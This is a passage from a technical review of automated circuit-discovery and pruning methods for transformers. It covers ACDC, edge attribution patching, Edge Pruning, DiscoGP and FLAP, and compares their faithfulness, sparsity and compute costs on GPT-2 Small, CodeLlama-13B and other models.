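where U is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squashes any number into that range, β controls how sharp the mask is, and θ is what gradient descent adjusts. Raising θ makes larger values of Z more likely. The stretch by 1.2 turns any S below about 0.08 into exactly 0 and any S above about 0.92 into exactly 1, so the mask can switch parts fully on or off while remaining adjustable. Training minimises the task loss plus a price on the average probability that a mask value is not zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets out the same mask and loss.

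Conmy and colleagues removed SP's classification layer and trained the mask to minimise KL divergence from the full model. They also used the mask to interpolate each component's activation between its normal and corrupted values. The original SP multiplied weights by the mask, which pushes outputs towards zero.

Both baselines still select nodes, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the kept nodes as part of the baselines' circuits. This puts the baselines at a disadvantage in a comparison of edges. ACDC also performed best in a separate comparison of nodes under the main settings, so that disadvantage doesn't explain its better results there.

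### What the comparison found

The best-known result comes from Greater-Than, the task of giving a war a plausible end year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and the resulting circuit contained all five component types they had described. However, the hand-made circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so this run found only about a quarter of it. The run also used the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones as its metric, instead of KL divergence.

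A single run at one threshold is little evidence of how well a method works, so Conmy and colleagues swept the threshold, or its equivalent in HISP and SP. At each setting they measured the share of the hand-found edges that the method recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives an ROC curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. The table gives these areas for edges.

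| Task | Metric | Removed edges get | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | corrupted values | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| IOI | task metric | corrupted values | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| IOI | KL divergence | zeros | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | corrupted values | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Greater-Than | task metric | corrupted values | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
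| Greater-Than | KL divergence | zeros | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | corrupted values | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Docstring | task metric | corrupted values | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | zeros | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

(In the docstring task, a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function.)

With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC scores highest on all three tasks. With the task metric, it comes last on two of them, including Greater-Than, where the run with 68 edges used that metric. Some of the very low areas under the curves may result from the deliberately pessimistic way Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve. On two toy transformers built to run a known program, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with corrupted values, the reverse of its results on IOI. Conmy and colleagues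 conclude that ACDC isn't robust and that the evidence doesn't show which method is best in general.

The reference circuits are also an unreliable standard, because people built them by hand and probably included some edges that do nothing while missing others that matter. The reference circuit for IOI has 1,041 edges, and its output still differs from the full model's by a KL divergence of 0.44.

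All three methods also tended to miss components that count against the correct answer. GPT-2 Small has "negative" heads that lower the logit of the correct name in IOI. Removing such a head raises the logit difference, so a search that maximises this difference favours removing it. ACDC with this metric didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. Some of the small circuits found by such searches had logit differences above 15, compared with an average of 4.11 for the full model on these prompts. KL divergence penalises this overshooting, but ACDC with KL divergence still recovered the negative heads only at a very low threshold, along with several heads that the original IOI study had not reported.

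ACDC and HISP can also miss heads when either one is enough to produce the output. In a toy example, the outputs of two heads, x and y, are combined as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. When both do, ACDC sets x to zero and removes it because the result doesn't change. Setting y to zero then changes the result to 0, so ACDC keeps y and reports only one of the two heads. HISP finds neither, because with both heads on, a small change in either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Hassibi and Stork had restored this sort of interaction to the pruning formula.

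In the last test, Conmy and colleagues checked whether the methods find circuits that aren't there. They took a small two-layer model that continues repeated patterns and shuffled parts of its weights. The resulting "reset" network no longer showed the behaviour, but its activations kept a similar overall size. A sound method should fail to find a circuit in it that reproduces the original model's predictions. All three methods did much better on the trained network. But HISP and SP with zeros, and to a lesser extent SP with corrupted values, also improved the fit of the reset network, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

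Cao and colleagues had run a similar check on the original SP, with mixed results. They used a BERT with every weight reset, where a lower score is better. SP did better than a standard probe on parsing sentences, scoring 39.8% against 42.8%, but slightly worse on tagging parts of speech, scoring 71.5% against 69.2%. A flexible enough search over masks can apparently create some of the behaviour it is meant to find. This is not a problem for pruning, because a subnetwork that does the task is useful whether the search found the behaviour or created it.

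### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced ACDC's repeated tests with a single estimate for each edge. Let yⱼ be the output of component j on the clean prompt and ỹⱼ its output on the corrupted one. The score of the edge from j to i is the size of

(ỹⱼ − yⱼ)·∂L/∂(input of i)

where L is now the task metric. This is the first-order formula from head pruning with the corrupted activation as ã, applied to an edge. Set ỹⱼ to zero and it becomes the pruning score. Conmy and colleagues had already noted that their version of HISP matches attribution patching, an existing technique for nodes, except for the absolute value.

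The formula takes little compute because all the edges that enter component i share one gradient. The component's input is a sum, so changing any one term moves the sum by the same amount. A forward pass on each prompt gives every yⱼ and ỹⱼ, and one backward pass gives every gradient, which is enough to score all 32,000 edges. The user then keeps the k edges with the highest scores. This saves a very large number of passes compared with ACDC, which tests each edge once. The number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, so Syed and colleagues overstate the saving when they write that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

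KL divergence doesn't work as L here because the divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient at that point is zero. Le Cun and colleagues dropped their first-order term for the same reason. Syed and colleagues instead use task metrics such as the logit difference. As written, the HISP formula has the same problem with KL divergence, so its KL results in the table must depend on some detail of how Conmy and colleagues ran it.

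Edge attribution patching had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Edge attribution patching did this well despite rather poor estimates. On the docstring task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Michel and colleagues had similarly found that their gradient ranking beat the measured one. Perhaps even the exact effect of removing one part alone only roughly predicts the effect of removing thousands at once. The reference circuits are also too rough to settle small differences. Syed and colleagues suggest using edge attribution patching to narrow the search and ACDC to refine the result, a combination that beat edge attribution patching alone on the docstring task.

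### What the methods were for

Conmy and colleagues considered whether their work might speed up AI development. In the main text, they cited H3 as a case in which mechanistic understanding led to a better architecture. In an impact statement in the appendix, they conceded that the biggest effect of better interpretability techniques could be more capable AI systems, or misuse. They judged that the benefits of transparency outweigh these risks, and described ACDC as a research tool that was not yet mature.

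On the five questions, ACDC and edge attribution patching count as circuit tools. Neither paper measured, or tried to measure, a gain in memory, speed or accuracy on real work. When Conmy and colleagues distinguish ACDC from pruning, they write that "our goal is not to speed up forward passes" and that their techniques generally slow them down. Syed and colleagues say the same of every technique in their paper.

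## Edge Pruning: compression techniques used to find circuits in a 13-billion-parameter model

ACDC tests edges one at a time, which takes too long on large models. Edge attribution patching is fast, but it scores each edge as if the rest of the network stayed intact. In 2024 Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to adjust the masks of all the edges together. Most of its techniques come from CoFi, the structured pruning method, and Danqi Chen of Princeton University co-wrote both papers.

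### What CoFi does

Earlier methods for pruning transformers removed either large units, such as whole layers, or small ones, such as attention heads and the dimensions inside an MLP. *Transfer Learning for Structured Pruning under Limited Task Data* describes CoFi (coarse- and fine-grained pruning), which learns masks for both at once. A head stays only if its own mask and its layer's mask are both on, so CoFi can remove an entire attention layer or individual heads within it. During pruning, distillation trains the remaining weights to match the original model layer by layer.

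The result is a smaller network that runs faster. *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* reports a pruned BERT with 34 million parameters, 60% fewer than the original. It ran twice as fast and scored 85.3% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A version with 13 million parameters, an 85% reduction, ran 4.6 times as fast and scored 83.4%. A rival method that drops whole layers scored 84.1% at double speed, even though it used a stronger starting model or teacher.

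Speed also depended on which parts a method removed. Block Pruning, another method compared with CoFi, never reached a tenfold speed-up, even when its pruned model was about as small as CoFi's. According to the paper, this is because large speed-ups require removing whole layers.

### From layers and heads to edges

Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give every edge a mask z, which blends the earlier component's clean output with its corrupted one. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a sparsity term.

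The masks are hard concrete masks, the same kind that Cao and colleagues used in Subnetwork Probing. Each value is a random number, squashed and stretched so that it can land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. The randomness solves a problem with the sparsity term. The number of edges in a circuit is a whole number that jumps when an edge goes, so it has no useful gradient, but the probability that a mask is not zero changes smoothly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use the same masks and in effect penalise this probability:

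P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β · log(0.1 / 1.1))

Gradient descent adjusts α, while β, set to 0.66, controls how sharp the mask is. The probability is 0.83 when log α is 0 and about 0.2 when log α is −3. Gradient descent can therefore lower the expected number of edges a little at a time.

With a fixed price on each edge, a researcher has to guess which price will give the desired sparsity. CoFi and Edge Pruning instead use a Lagrangian term, which lets the researcher name a target. If s is the current edge sparsity and t the target, the term is

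λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

Gradient descent changes the masks to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it. While the circuit has too many edges, t − s is positive and both λs grow, so the penalty for extra edges grows too. If the search removes too many edges, λ₁ falls.

On GPT-2 Small, the target sparsity t rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the circuit loses its edges gradually. Runs tended to settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the final t above 1. No circuit can reach that sparsity, but the higher target keeps training pushed toward removing edges. At the end, Edge Pruning rounds each mask to 0 or 1 using a threshold, usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

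The search had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node and multiplied it by the masks of the node's outgoing edges. Switching off one node mask then removes all of those edges at once, much as CoFi's layer masks remove many heads.

Edge masks also require a change to the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, components read from a shared running total of earlier outputs. With edge masks, each component reads its own mixture of those outputs. Edge Pruning therefore uses a "disentangled" residual stream, which stores the outputs as a list and adds them up separately for each component. By the end of GPT-2 Small, the list holds 157 vectors for each token (the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLPs), while the ordinary model needs one. Edge Pruning also has to store the outputs from the corrupted prompt. As a result, the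 search takes more GPU memory than ordinary structured pruning.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a harder version of IOI, with 30 sentence templates instead of one. They scored the circuits on 36,084 prompts not used in the search, whereas earlier studies had tested circuits on the same prompts used to find them. The table gives results at 96.6% edge sparsity, with every run on one H100 GPU.

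| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

At this sparsity, both older methods do worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of about 0.69. With 200 examples, Edge Pruning takes about a seventh as long as ACDC but 131 times as long as attribution patching. Its running time barely changes with more data because it always processes 96,000 prompts (3,000 steps of 32), repeating examples when the dataset is smaller. Attribution patching takes longer with each added prompt, and on this task its circuits got slightly worse with more data.

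The gap was smaller on easier tasks. With a single IOI template, or when the task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, Edge Pruning was competitive with other methods at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that rough estimates are good enough when a task has one template or very few possible answers. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two toy transformers built to run known programs, which ACDC had already done with zero ablation.

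Twelve runs from different random starting points gave almost the same sparsity and faithfulness but different circuits. A typical pair shared 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims more generally that one task can have several distinct circuits that are each faithful, sparse and complete. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the model does the task, but an engineer who wants a small model can use whichever circuit takes the least compute to run.

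Attribution patching can also speed up Edge Pruning. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use attribution scores to discard the least promising edges and set the starting values of the remaining masks, then run Edge Pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, at about 94% edge sparsity, this took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone, with almost the same KL divergence (0.188 against 0.190). The first step uses a lenient cut-off because some heads matter only in combination with others. At high sparsity, attribution patching alone dropped some of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but the hybrid kept them. The hybrid reduces the time needed to find a circuit, not the time the model takes to answer a prompt, and Gu and colleagues tested it on only one task and one model.

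Mask learning has less of an advantage in a broader comparison than in the table. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models, and found that attribution and mask optimisation were the best approaches for locating circuits. Mask learning therefore shares the top rank with attribution, which is faster. One likely reason is that attribution has improved. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists the benchmark's two best attribution methods as edge attribution patching with corrupted activations and EAP-IG, a refinement that uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

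The scoring also differs, because the benchmark measures the area under a curve of faithfulness across many circuit sizes, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). A method can score well overall and still fail at 96.6% sparsity. In the shared task, a competition built on the benchmark, entries that combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well.

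### CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, Meta's code-writing model, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". To find out whether the model does this the same way when given only an instruction as when given three worked examples, they searched for one circuit in each setting.

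| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 653 edges, nearly two thirds of the edges in the smaller circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share less than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the performance in both settings.

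The instruction circuit is only 2.75 points less accurate than the full model, but the two give the same answer on just 90% of prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", about 6.4% of prompts are ones the full model gets right and the circuit gets wrong, and about 3.6% are the reverse. A compression engineer would care about the net loss, but all 10% count against the circuit as an explanation of CodeLlama.

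Each of the two searches took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,120 GPU-hours per circuit, while a typical search on GPT-2 Small took 45 minutes on one GPU. Even with so few edges left, Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region, where one head attends from an operator such as "and" to the value before it, and a later head attends from the next value back to the operator. They suggest that this pair computes the expression's value, but they haven't tested this.

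### Why the circuit is not 3,700 times smaller

The instruction circuit has one edge for every 3,720 in the full model, an edge sparsity of 99.97%. Reducing CodeLlama-13B's parameter count by the same factor would leave about 3.5 million parameters. That is about one and a third attention heads, since each head in CodeLlama has 4 × 5,120 × 128 = 2,621,440 weights.

The circuit is much larger than that because edges have no weights of their own. A head with only one incoming and one outgoing edge left keeps nearly all of its 2.6 million weights, and an MLP in the same position keeps all 212 million. CodeLlama has 1,600 heads and 40 MLPs, and each needs at least one outgoing edge to affect the answer. With 1,041 edges, at most 1,041 of these components can affect the answer, and at least 599 have no effect. If all 599 are heads, deleting them would save about 1.6 billion parameters, or 12%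 of the model.

The real reduction could be much larger if the surviving edges are concentrated on a few components. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report how many nodes remain, only their search target of 70% node sparsity.

Haider and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small for the IOI task and got a circuit with 94.8% of the edges removed. The circuit still used 82 of the 144 heads and all 12 MLPs. Deleting the other 62 heads would remove 12.2 million of the 84.9 million weights in the model's heads and MLPs, or 14%.

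Even that saving isn't available when the circuits are run as they were tested, because all 3,871,779 edges missing from the CodeLlama circuit still carry values from a full run of the model on a corrupted prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues don't claim this saving, and they describe their work as adapting pruning for circuit discovery instead of compression.

### DiscoGP: masks on weights and edges

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits that work on their own. Their method, DiscoGP, learns a mask for every edge and for every weight outside the embedding tables, and replaces whatever it removes with zeros.

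They object to corrupted activations because these hardly differ from the clean ones. On IOI, the signals passed along edges had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the clean and corrupted prompts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. When an unrelated sentence replaced the corrupted prompt, the similarity was 0.597. This supports Li and Janson's concern that "removed" parts still supply useful information.

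DiscoGP's loss is lower when the circuit gives the full model's answers and when the circuit is sparse. The loss also has a completeness term, which is lower when the complement (everything in the model outside the circuit) assigns equal probability to all the possible answers. If the complement can still do the task, the circuit must have missed something.

On IOI, DiscoGP kept 1.8% of the weights, 2.0% of the edges and 17.3% of the nodes, and the circuit predicted the right name every time. An ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges scored 51.6% under the same conditions, close to chance. García-Carrasco and colleagues saw performance fall similarly when they deleted everything outside a circuit found by existing methods.

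The completeness test separated the methods less well. DiscoGP's complement scored 49.2%, as it should, but the ACDC circuit's complement scored 50.6%, even though that circuit couldn't do the task either. Evidently, zeroing a few percent of GPT-2 Small's edges can break the task even when those edges alone can't perform it.

DiscoGP sets the parts it removes to zero, so an engineer could delete them. How much smaller the matrices would get depends on the task. For factual questions, such as the capital of Canada, the circuit kept only 3.3% of the weights, but they were spread over 80.8% of the nodes. Most of the model's matrices would keep their shape and consist almost entirely of zeros. A sparse kernel might run fast on such matrices, but Yu and colleagues report densities and accuracies, not running times.

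The circuits also reproduce less of the full model's behavior than their accuracy suggests. Yu and colleagues compare predictions over the possible answers only, since they don't expect a circuit to preserve anything else. When Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI and compared predictions over the whole vocabulary, the circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in 93% of prompts, but its predictions had a KL divergence of 6.7 from GPT-2 Small's. Such a circuit can rank Mary above John while giving most of the probability to some other word.

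Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, later applied DiscoGP to two speech models and found that it sometimes made a model more accurate. On a vowel recognition test, the full Wav2Vec 2.0 model with a trained classifier on top scored 55.3%. A circuit with 3.1% of the model's weights and 0.6% of its edges scored 85.6%, compared with 77.8% after further training of the model's top two layers.

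The baselines cast doubt on whether this is a capability gain from a circuit tool. The same search on a network with random weights scored 74.3%, also far above the full pretrained model. Choosing which weights to keep is evidently a form of training, and Wei and colleagues list the extra trainable parameters as one possible reason for the gains. Training only two layers is also a weak baseline for a search that adjusts a mask on every weight in the model. The gains were inconsistent too. On spoken keyword recognition, the circuit from the other model, HuBERT, scored 91.4%, against 97.8% for the full model.

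Wei and colleagues say that their work is not about compression, and they mention lower latency only as a possibility. They also developed a version of DiscoGP whose search needs less memory because attention heads can choose only among outputs from the current and previous layers. This restriction doesn't shrink the model.

### Pruning down to single neurons

In December 2025, Haider and colleagues published a method that masks whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads and individual neurons instead of edges, and trains all the masks in one run. If a block's mask ends at zero, the method removes the block and everything inside it. The design is close to CoFi's, except that the weights stay frozen and corrupted activations replace those of the removed parts.

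On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method removed 76% of the heads and half of the MLPs, along with many neurons in the remaining MLPs. Based on the per-layer counts, its circuit holds at most 24% of the weights in the model's heads and MLPs, compared with 86% for the Edge Pruning circuit. The two circuits picked the right name about equally often (95.8% against 95.2%), but the smaller one was less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.47 against 0.17. On Greater-Than, the method kept only nine heads and emptied four consecutive layers. If those layers could be deleted, the model would probably run noticeably faster, since CoFi got its largest speed-ups from removing whole layers.

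The search is also cheaper than Edge Pruning because it doesn't need a list of every earlier output.

| Method | Peak GPU memory | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-granular node pruning | 6.3 GB | 350 s |
| DiscoGP | 17.6 GB | 2,926 s |
| Edge Pruning | 33.4 GB | 2,756 s |
| Edge attribution patching | 72.8 GB | 21 s |

The figure for attribution patching is high because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch, and smaller batches would reduce it. The times for Edge Pruning and attribution patching are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues published for an H100, but Haider and colleagues ran their own experiments on an A100, an older GPU. The time comparison is therefore only approximate, and the older GPU probably makes the new method look slower than it would on an H100.

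The low memory use let the researchers search Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a single 40 GB GPU. On IOI, they removed 91% of its heads but only 28% of its MLP blocks. MLPs hold most of a Llama model's weights, so the share of heads removed overstates how much smaller the model could get. However, the search also removed many neurons inside the remaining MLPs. They didn't run the older methods on the Llama models because they thought this would take too much computing power.

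Haider and colleagues chose corrupted activations because, they argue, using zeros or means may let the search learn a new way to do the task instead of finding the one the model uses. The results on random speech networks suggest that this is a real danger. But with corrupted activations, nobody can delete the removed parts. Nobody has reported what happens to these circuits when constants replace the corrupted activations.

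None of the papers on Edge Pruning, DiscoGP, the hybrid or node pruning reports the latency of a standalone model built from a circuit. Any times they give are for the search. CoFi, the compression method that Edge Pruning is based on, has measured speed-ups.

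## What ordinary pruning keeps and destroys in known circuits

Edge Pruning, DiscoGP and node pruning each train a mask for one task, which takes minutes to hours. Many pruning methods for large language models skip this training. They run some text through the model, score every part and delete the lowest-scoring parts. Andersen and colleagues tested whether such a method also finds circuits. They pruned attention heads from GPT-2 Small and compared the remaining heads with the circuits found by path patching, which Wang and colleagues had used to trace the IOI circuit.

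### Path patching

Path patching measures how strongly one component, the sender, affects the output through another, the receiver. A researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but feeds the receiver the sender's value from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference changes a lot, the connection matters.

The search starts with the final logits as the receiver and tries every head as a sender. On IOI, this round finds the heads that copy the remaining name into the answer. Those heads become the next receivers, and the researcher tests how every earlier head affects them. The search works back through the layers until no new heads turn up. Each receiver needs a separate test of every earlier head, so the number of tests grows steeply in models with many heads.

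Andersen and colleagues automated the choice of heads by adapting a procedure from Zhang and Nanda. Their version adds a head to the circuit if its effect exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, with a stricter cut-off in early layers. They tried 16 combinations of thresholds per task and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 75% of the full model's logit difference. If none did, they chose a compromise between performance and size. The search covers only attention heads and leaves the MLPs unchanged.

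### The FLAP score

The pruning method in the comparison is FLAP, which An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, designed to shrink models without retraining. It scores channels, the single numbers that enter a weight matrix. Suppose channel j has the value xⱼ and multiplies the column of weights Wⱼ. Replacing xⱼ with its average x̄ⱼ changes the layer's output by Wⱼ·(x̄ⱼ − xⱼ). The squared size of that change, averaged over sample texts, is FLAP's score:

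score of channel j = (variance of xⱼ) · ‖Wⱼ‖²

FLAP deletes the channels with the lowest scores, treating each attention head's channels as a group, and adds each deleted channel's mean contribution, Wⱼ·x̄ⱼ, to the layer as a constant. This permanently mean-ablates the parts of the model where mean ablation does the least harm.

Pruning half of LLaMA-7B with this method cut its parameters from 6.74 to 3.26 billion and raised its generation speed from 25.84 to 42.88 tokens per second, a 66% gain, but perplexity rose from 12.62 to 31.80. The pruning took three to five minutes on one GPU.

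FLAP rescales its channel scores so that every layer has the same mean and spread, then ranks the channels across the whole model. This lets it cut more from some layers than from others, which mattered more than the choice of score. Perplexity was 31.80 with FLAP's full method and 57.57 when every layer lost an equal share. Replacing FLAP's score with either of two cruder ones, while still letting the share vary by layer, gave 33.33 and 34.09. A circuit tool that supplied better scores would have had little room to improve on FLAP's result.

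### Scoring the difference between two prompts

Some heads do the same thing on any text, such as a previous-token head, which always attends to the token just before the current one. FLAP usually gives such a head a high score because the words it copies, and therefore its output, change from text to text. If its output never varied, its score would be zero. An induction head, however, becomes active only if the text contains a repetition.

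Andersen and colleagues wanted a score that favours heads of the second kind, so they built Contrastive-FLAP. It scores a part by

|W| · ‖X_clean − X_corrupted‖

where X holds the part's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. The two IOI prompts differ in one name, so a previous-token head copies almost the same information on both. The difference is close to zero, and so is the head's score.

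The two scores can rank channels in opposite orders. In an invented example with four clean prompts, channel A has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and it has the same values on the corrupted versions. Channel B responds to a repeated name, so it is 2 on every clean prompt and 0 on every corrupted one. With all weights equal to 1, FLAP scores A at 6.7 and B at 0, while Contrastive-FLAP scores A at 0 and B at 4.

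The paper's appendix instead describes computing a FLAP score on each set of prompts and subtracting one score from the other. That version would give both A and B a score of zero, because neither channel's variance differs between the two sets. The two versions can rank heads differently, so anyone reproducing the work would have to find out which one produced the results.

### Heads kept and heads lost

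For each of five tasks, Andersen and colleagues looked for the smallest pruned set of heads that performed as well as the path-patching circuit. The path-patching circuit was always smaller, by at least 47.62% compared with FLAP's and at least 4.17% compared with Contrastive-FLAP's. A 4.17% difference is one head in 24, so the contrastive score came very close on at least one task.

FLAP and Contrastive-FLAP both kept about 86% of the heads in the path-patching circuits, but FLAP removed 45% of all heads on average, while Contrastive-FLAP removed 68%. Random pruning would keep 55% of the circuit heads at the first sparsity and 32% at the second, so the contrastive score is much more informative by this measure. The gap was widest on the task of choosing "he" or "she", where FLAP needed 87 of the 144 heads to preserve 73% of the logit difference. Contrastive-FLAP preserved 75% with 38 heads,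 including every head in the path-patching circuit.

FLAP also starts losing relevant heads early. On the induction task, it dropped the first reference head at 13% sparsity, whereas Contrastive-FLAP kept them all until 57%. IOI was the exception, as FLAP lost half of the reference heads slightly later than Contrastive-FLAP did, at 92% sparsity compared with 90%.

### Can pruning replace circuit discovery?

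Andersen and colleagues conclude that pruning is inadequate for circuit discovery, because pruned circuits are too large and pruning ignores how heads work together. The size gap on the pronoun task supports them, since path patching found a circuit of only five heads. But the comparison is biased towards path patching in several ways.

The reference circuits come from path patching, so the 86% figures measure agreement with that one method and don't show how many heads the model uses. Path patching results also vary. For IOI, path patching by hand found 15 heads and the automatic version found 21, with 14 in common. The automatic version returned between 13 and 115 heads, depending on the thresholds.

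The comparison of sizes doesn't depend on those overlaps, but it does depend on how Andersen and colleagues measured performance. They gave every head outside the circuit its corrupted value and left out FLAP's constants. FLAP selects heads that a constant can replace, so they tested it with a replacement it wasn't designed for. In the invented example, FLAP would delete channel B and write the value 2 into the layer, and the model would still complete the task prompts. In the test, B drops to 0 and the model loses the signal that a name repeats. Leaving out the constant makes sense when looking for a circuit, because the constant hides the component that detects the repetition. But the result then shows that FLAP is poor at identifying circuits, and is little evidence of how well a model pruned with FLAP does the task.

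Some of the pruned circuits also did about as well as those found by path patching. On the docstring task, a Contrastive-FLAP circuit with 52 heads preserved 69% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference, while a path-patching circuit with 46 heads preserved 65%. The Contrastive-FLAP circuit contained only 72% of the path-patching circuit's heads, and Andersen and colleagues accept that the path-patching circuit may not be the only good one. On IOI in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Contrastive-FLAP kept 219 heads and preserved 71%, while path patching kept 221 and preserved 73%.

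Pruning also includes more than single-pass scoring. The CoFi-style masks of Haider and colleagues, for example, can account for heads that depend on each other. On Llama 3.2-1B, five runs of their search from different starting points chose largely the same heads, which is more consistent than Edge Pruning was on GPT-2 Small. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that scoring heads separately in one pass usually keeps more heads than path patching does.

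### Pruning as a first step

Even a rough score can rule out many heads cheaply. Accelerated Path Patching (APP) uses both FLAP scores to do this:

1. Prune the model with FLAP, stopping before a sharp drop in performance.
2. Do the same with Contrastive-FLAP.
3. Merge the two sets of remaining heads.
4. Run path patching on the merged set only.

The merge is necessary because a task can depend on heads that behave the same on every prompt. Induction, for instance, relies on previous-token heads, which the contrastive score tends to discard.

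Andersen and colleagues report that the first three steps cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average, but their results for four models and five tasks suggest that 56% is the smallest cut and the average is about 65%. The whole procedure needed 59.63% to 93.27% less computation than path patching on the full model. Computation can fall by more than the number of heads because path patching tests pairs of senders and receivers. If both groups shrank by 56%, the number of pairs would fall by 81%.

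APP's circuits preserved 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching, though they were also slightly smaller. APP can't recover a head that the pruning step has discarded, and on IOI in GPT-2 Large it found fewer than half of the reference heads. Its circuit there preserved 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the circuit from the full search.

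Here a compression method reduced the computation needed for interpretability, which is the reverse of the claim that interpretability tools speed up capabilities. Andersen and colleagues do suggest a benefit in the other direction. They call Contrastive-FLAP promising as a pruning method because it removes more heads than FLAP at the same performance. On the five questions, this counts as a gain only in the number of heads removed on toy tasks. To find out whether the model runs faster, someone would still have to delete the heads, replace them with constants and time it.

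### Circuits that vanish and circuits that flip

Andersen and colleagues asked which heads survive pruning. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, examined whether the surviving heads still perform their functions. They made 12 pruned versions of GPT-2 Small, one for each combination of component (attention heads or MLP neurons), selection method (smallest weights or random) and amount removed (30%, 50% or 70%). They set the removed parts to zero and did no recovery training.

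They used direct logit attribution to measure each head's contribution. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the logit difference on an IOI prompt is the sum of their individual contributions. In the intact model, the four "name mover" heads, which copy the remaining name into the answer, together add 3.576 to the logit difference.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the half of the heads with the smallest weights, and the contribution of the name movers, the heads that write the IOI answer, fell to exactly zero. They call this circuit zeroing. Name movers tend to have small weights, so magnitude pruning deletes them early. Without them, the model chose the right name 45.7% of the time, close to chance.

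Removing the 30% of neurons with the smallest weights caused what the paper calls circuit inversion. All 26 heads of the IOI circuit were still in place, but the contribution of the name movers fell from +3.576 to −1.102. The pruned model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, the worst result of the twelve. One of the name movers now gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one, so it still copied names but copied the wrong one. Other heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Path patching showed that this influence had slightly reversed, which is the likely cause.

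The contribution of the negative heads, which normally counts against the correct name, also changed sign. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list this as further harm, but by their own sign convention the contribution now favours the correct name. That fits the rest of the account, since heads that suppress whichever name they attend to would help the correct name if they attended to the wrong one.

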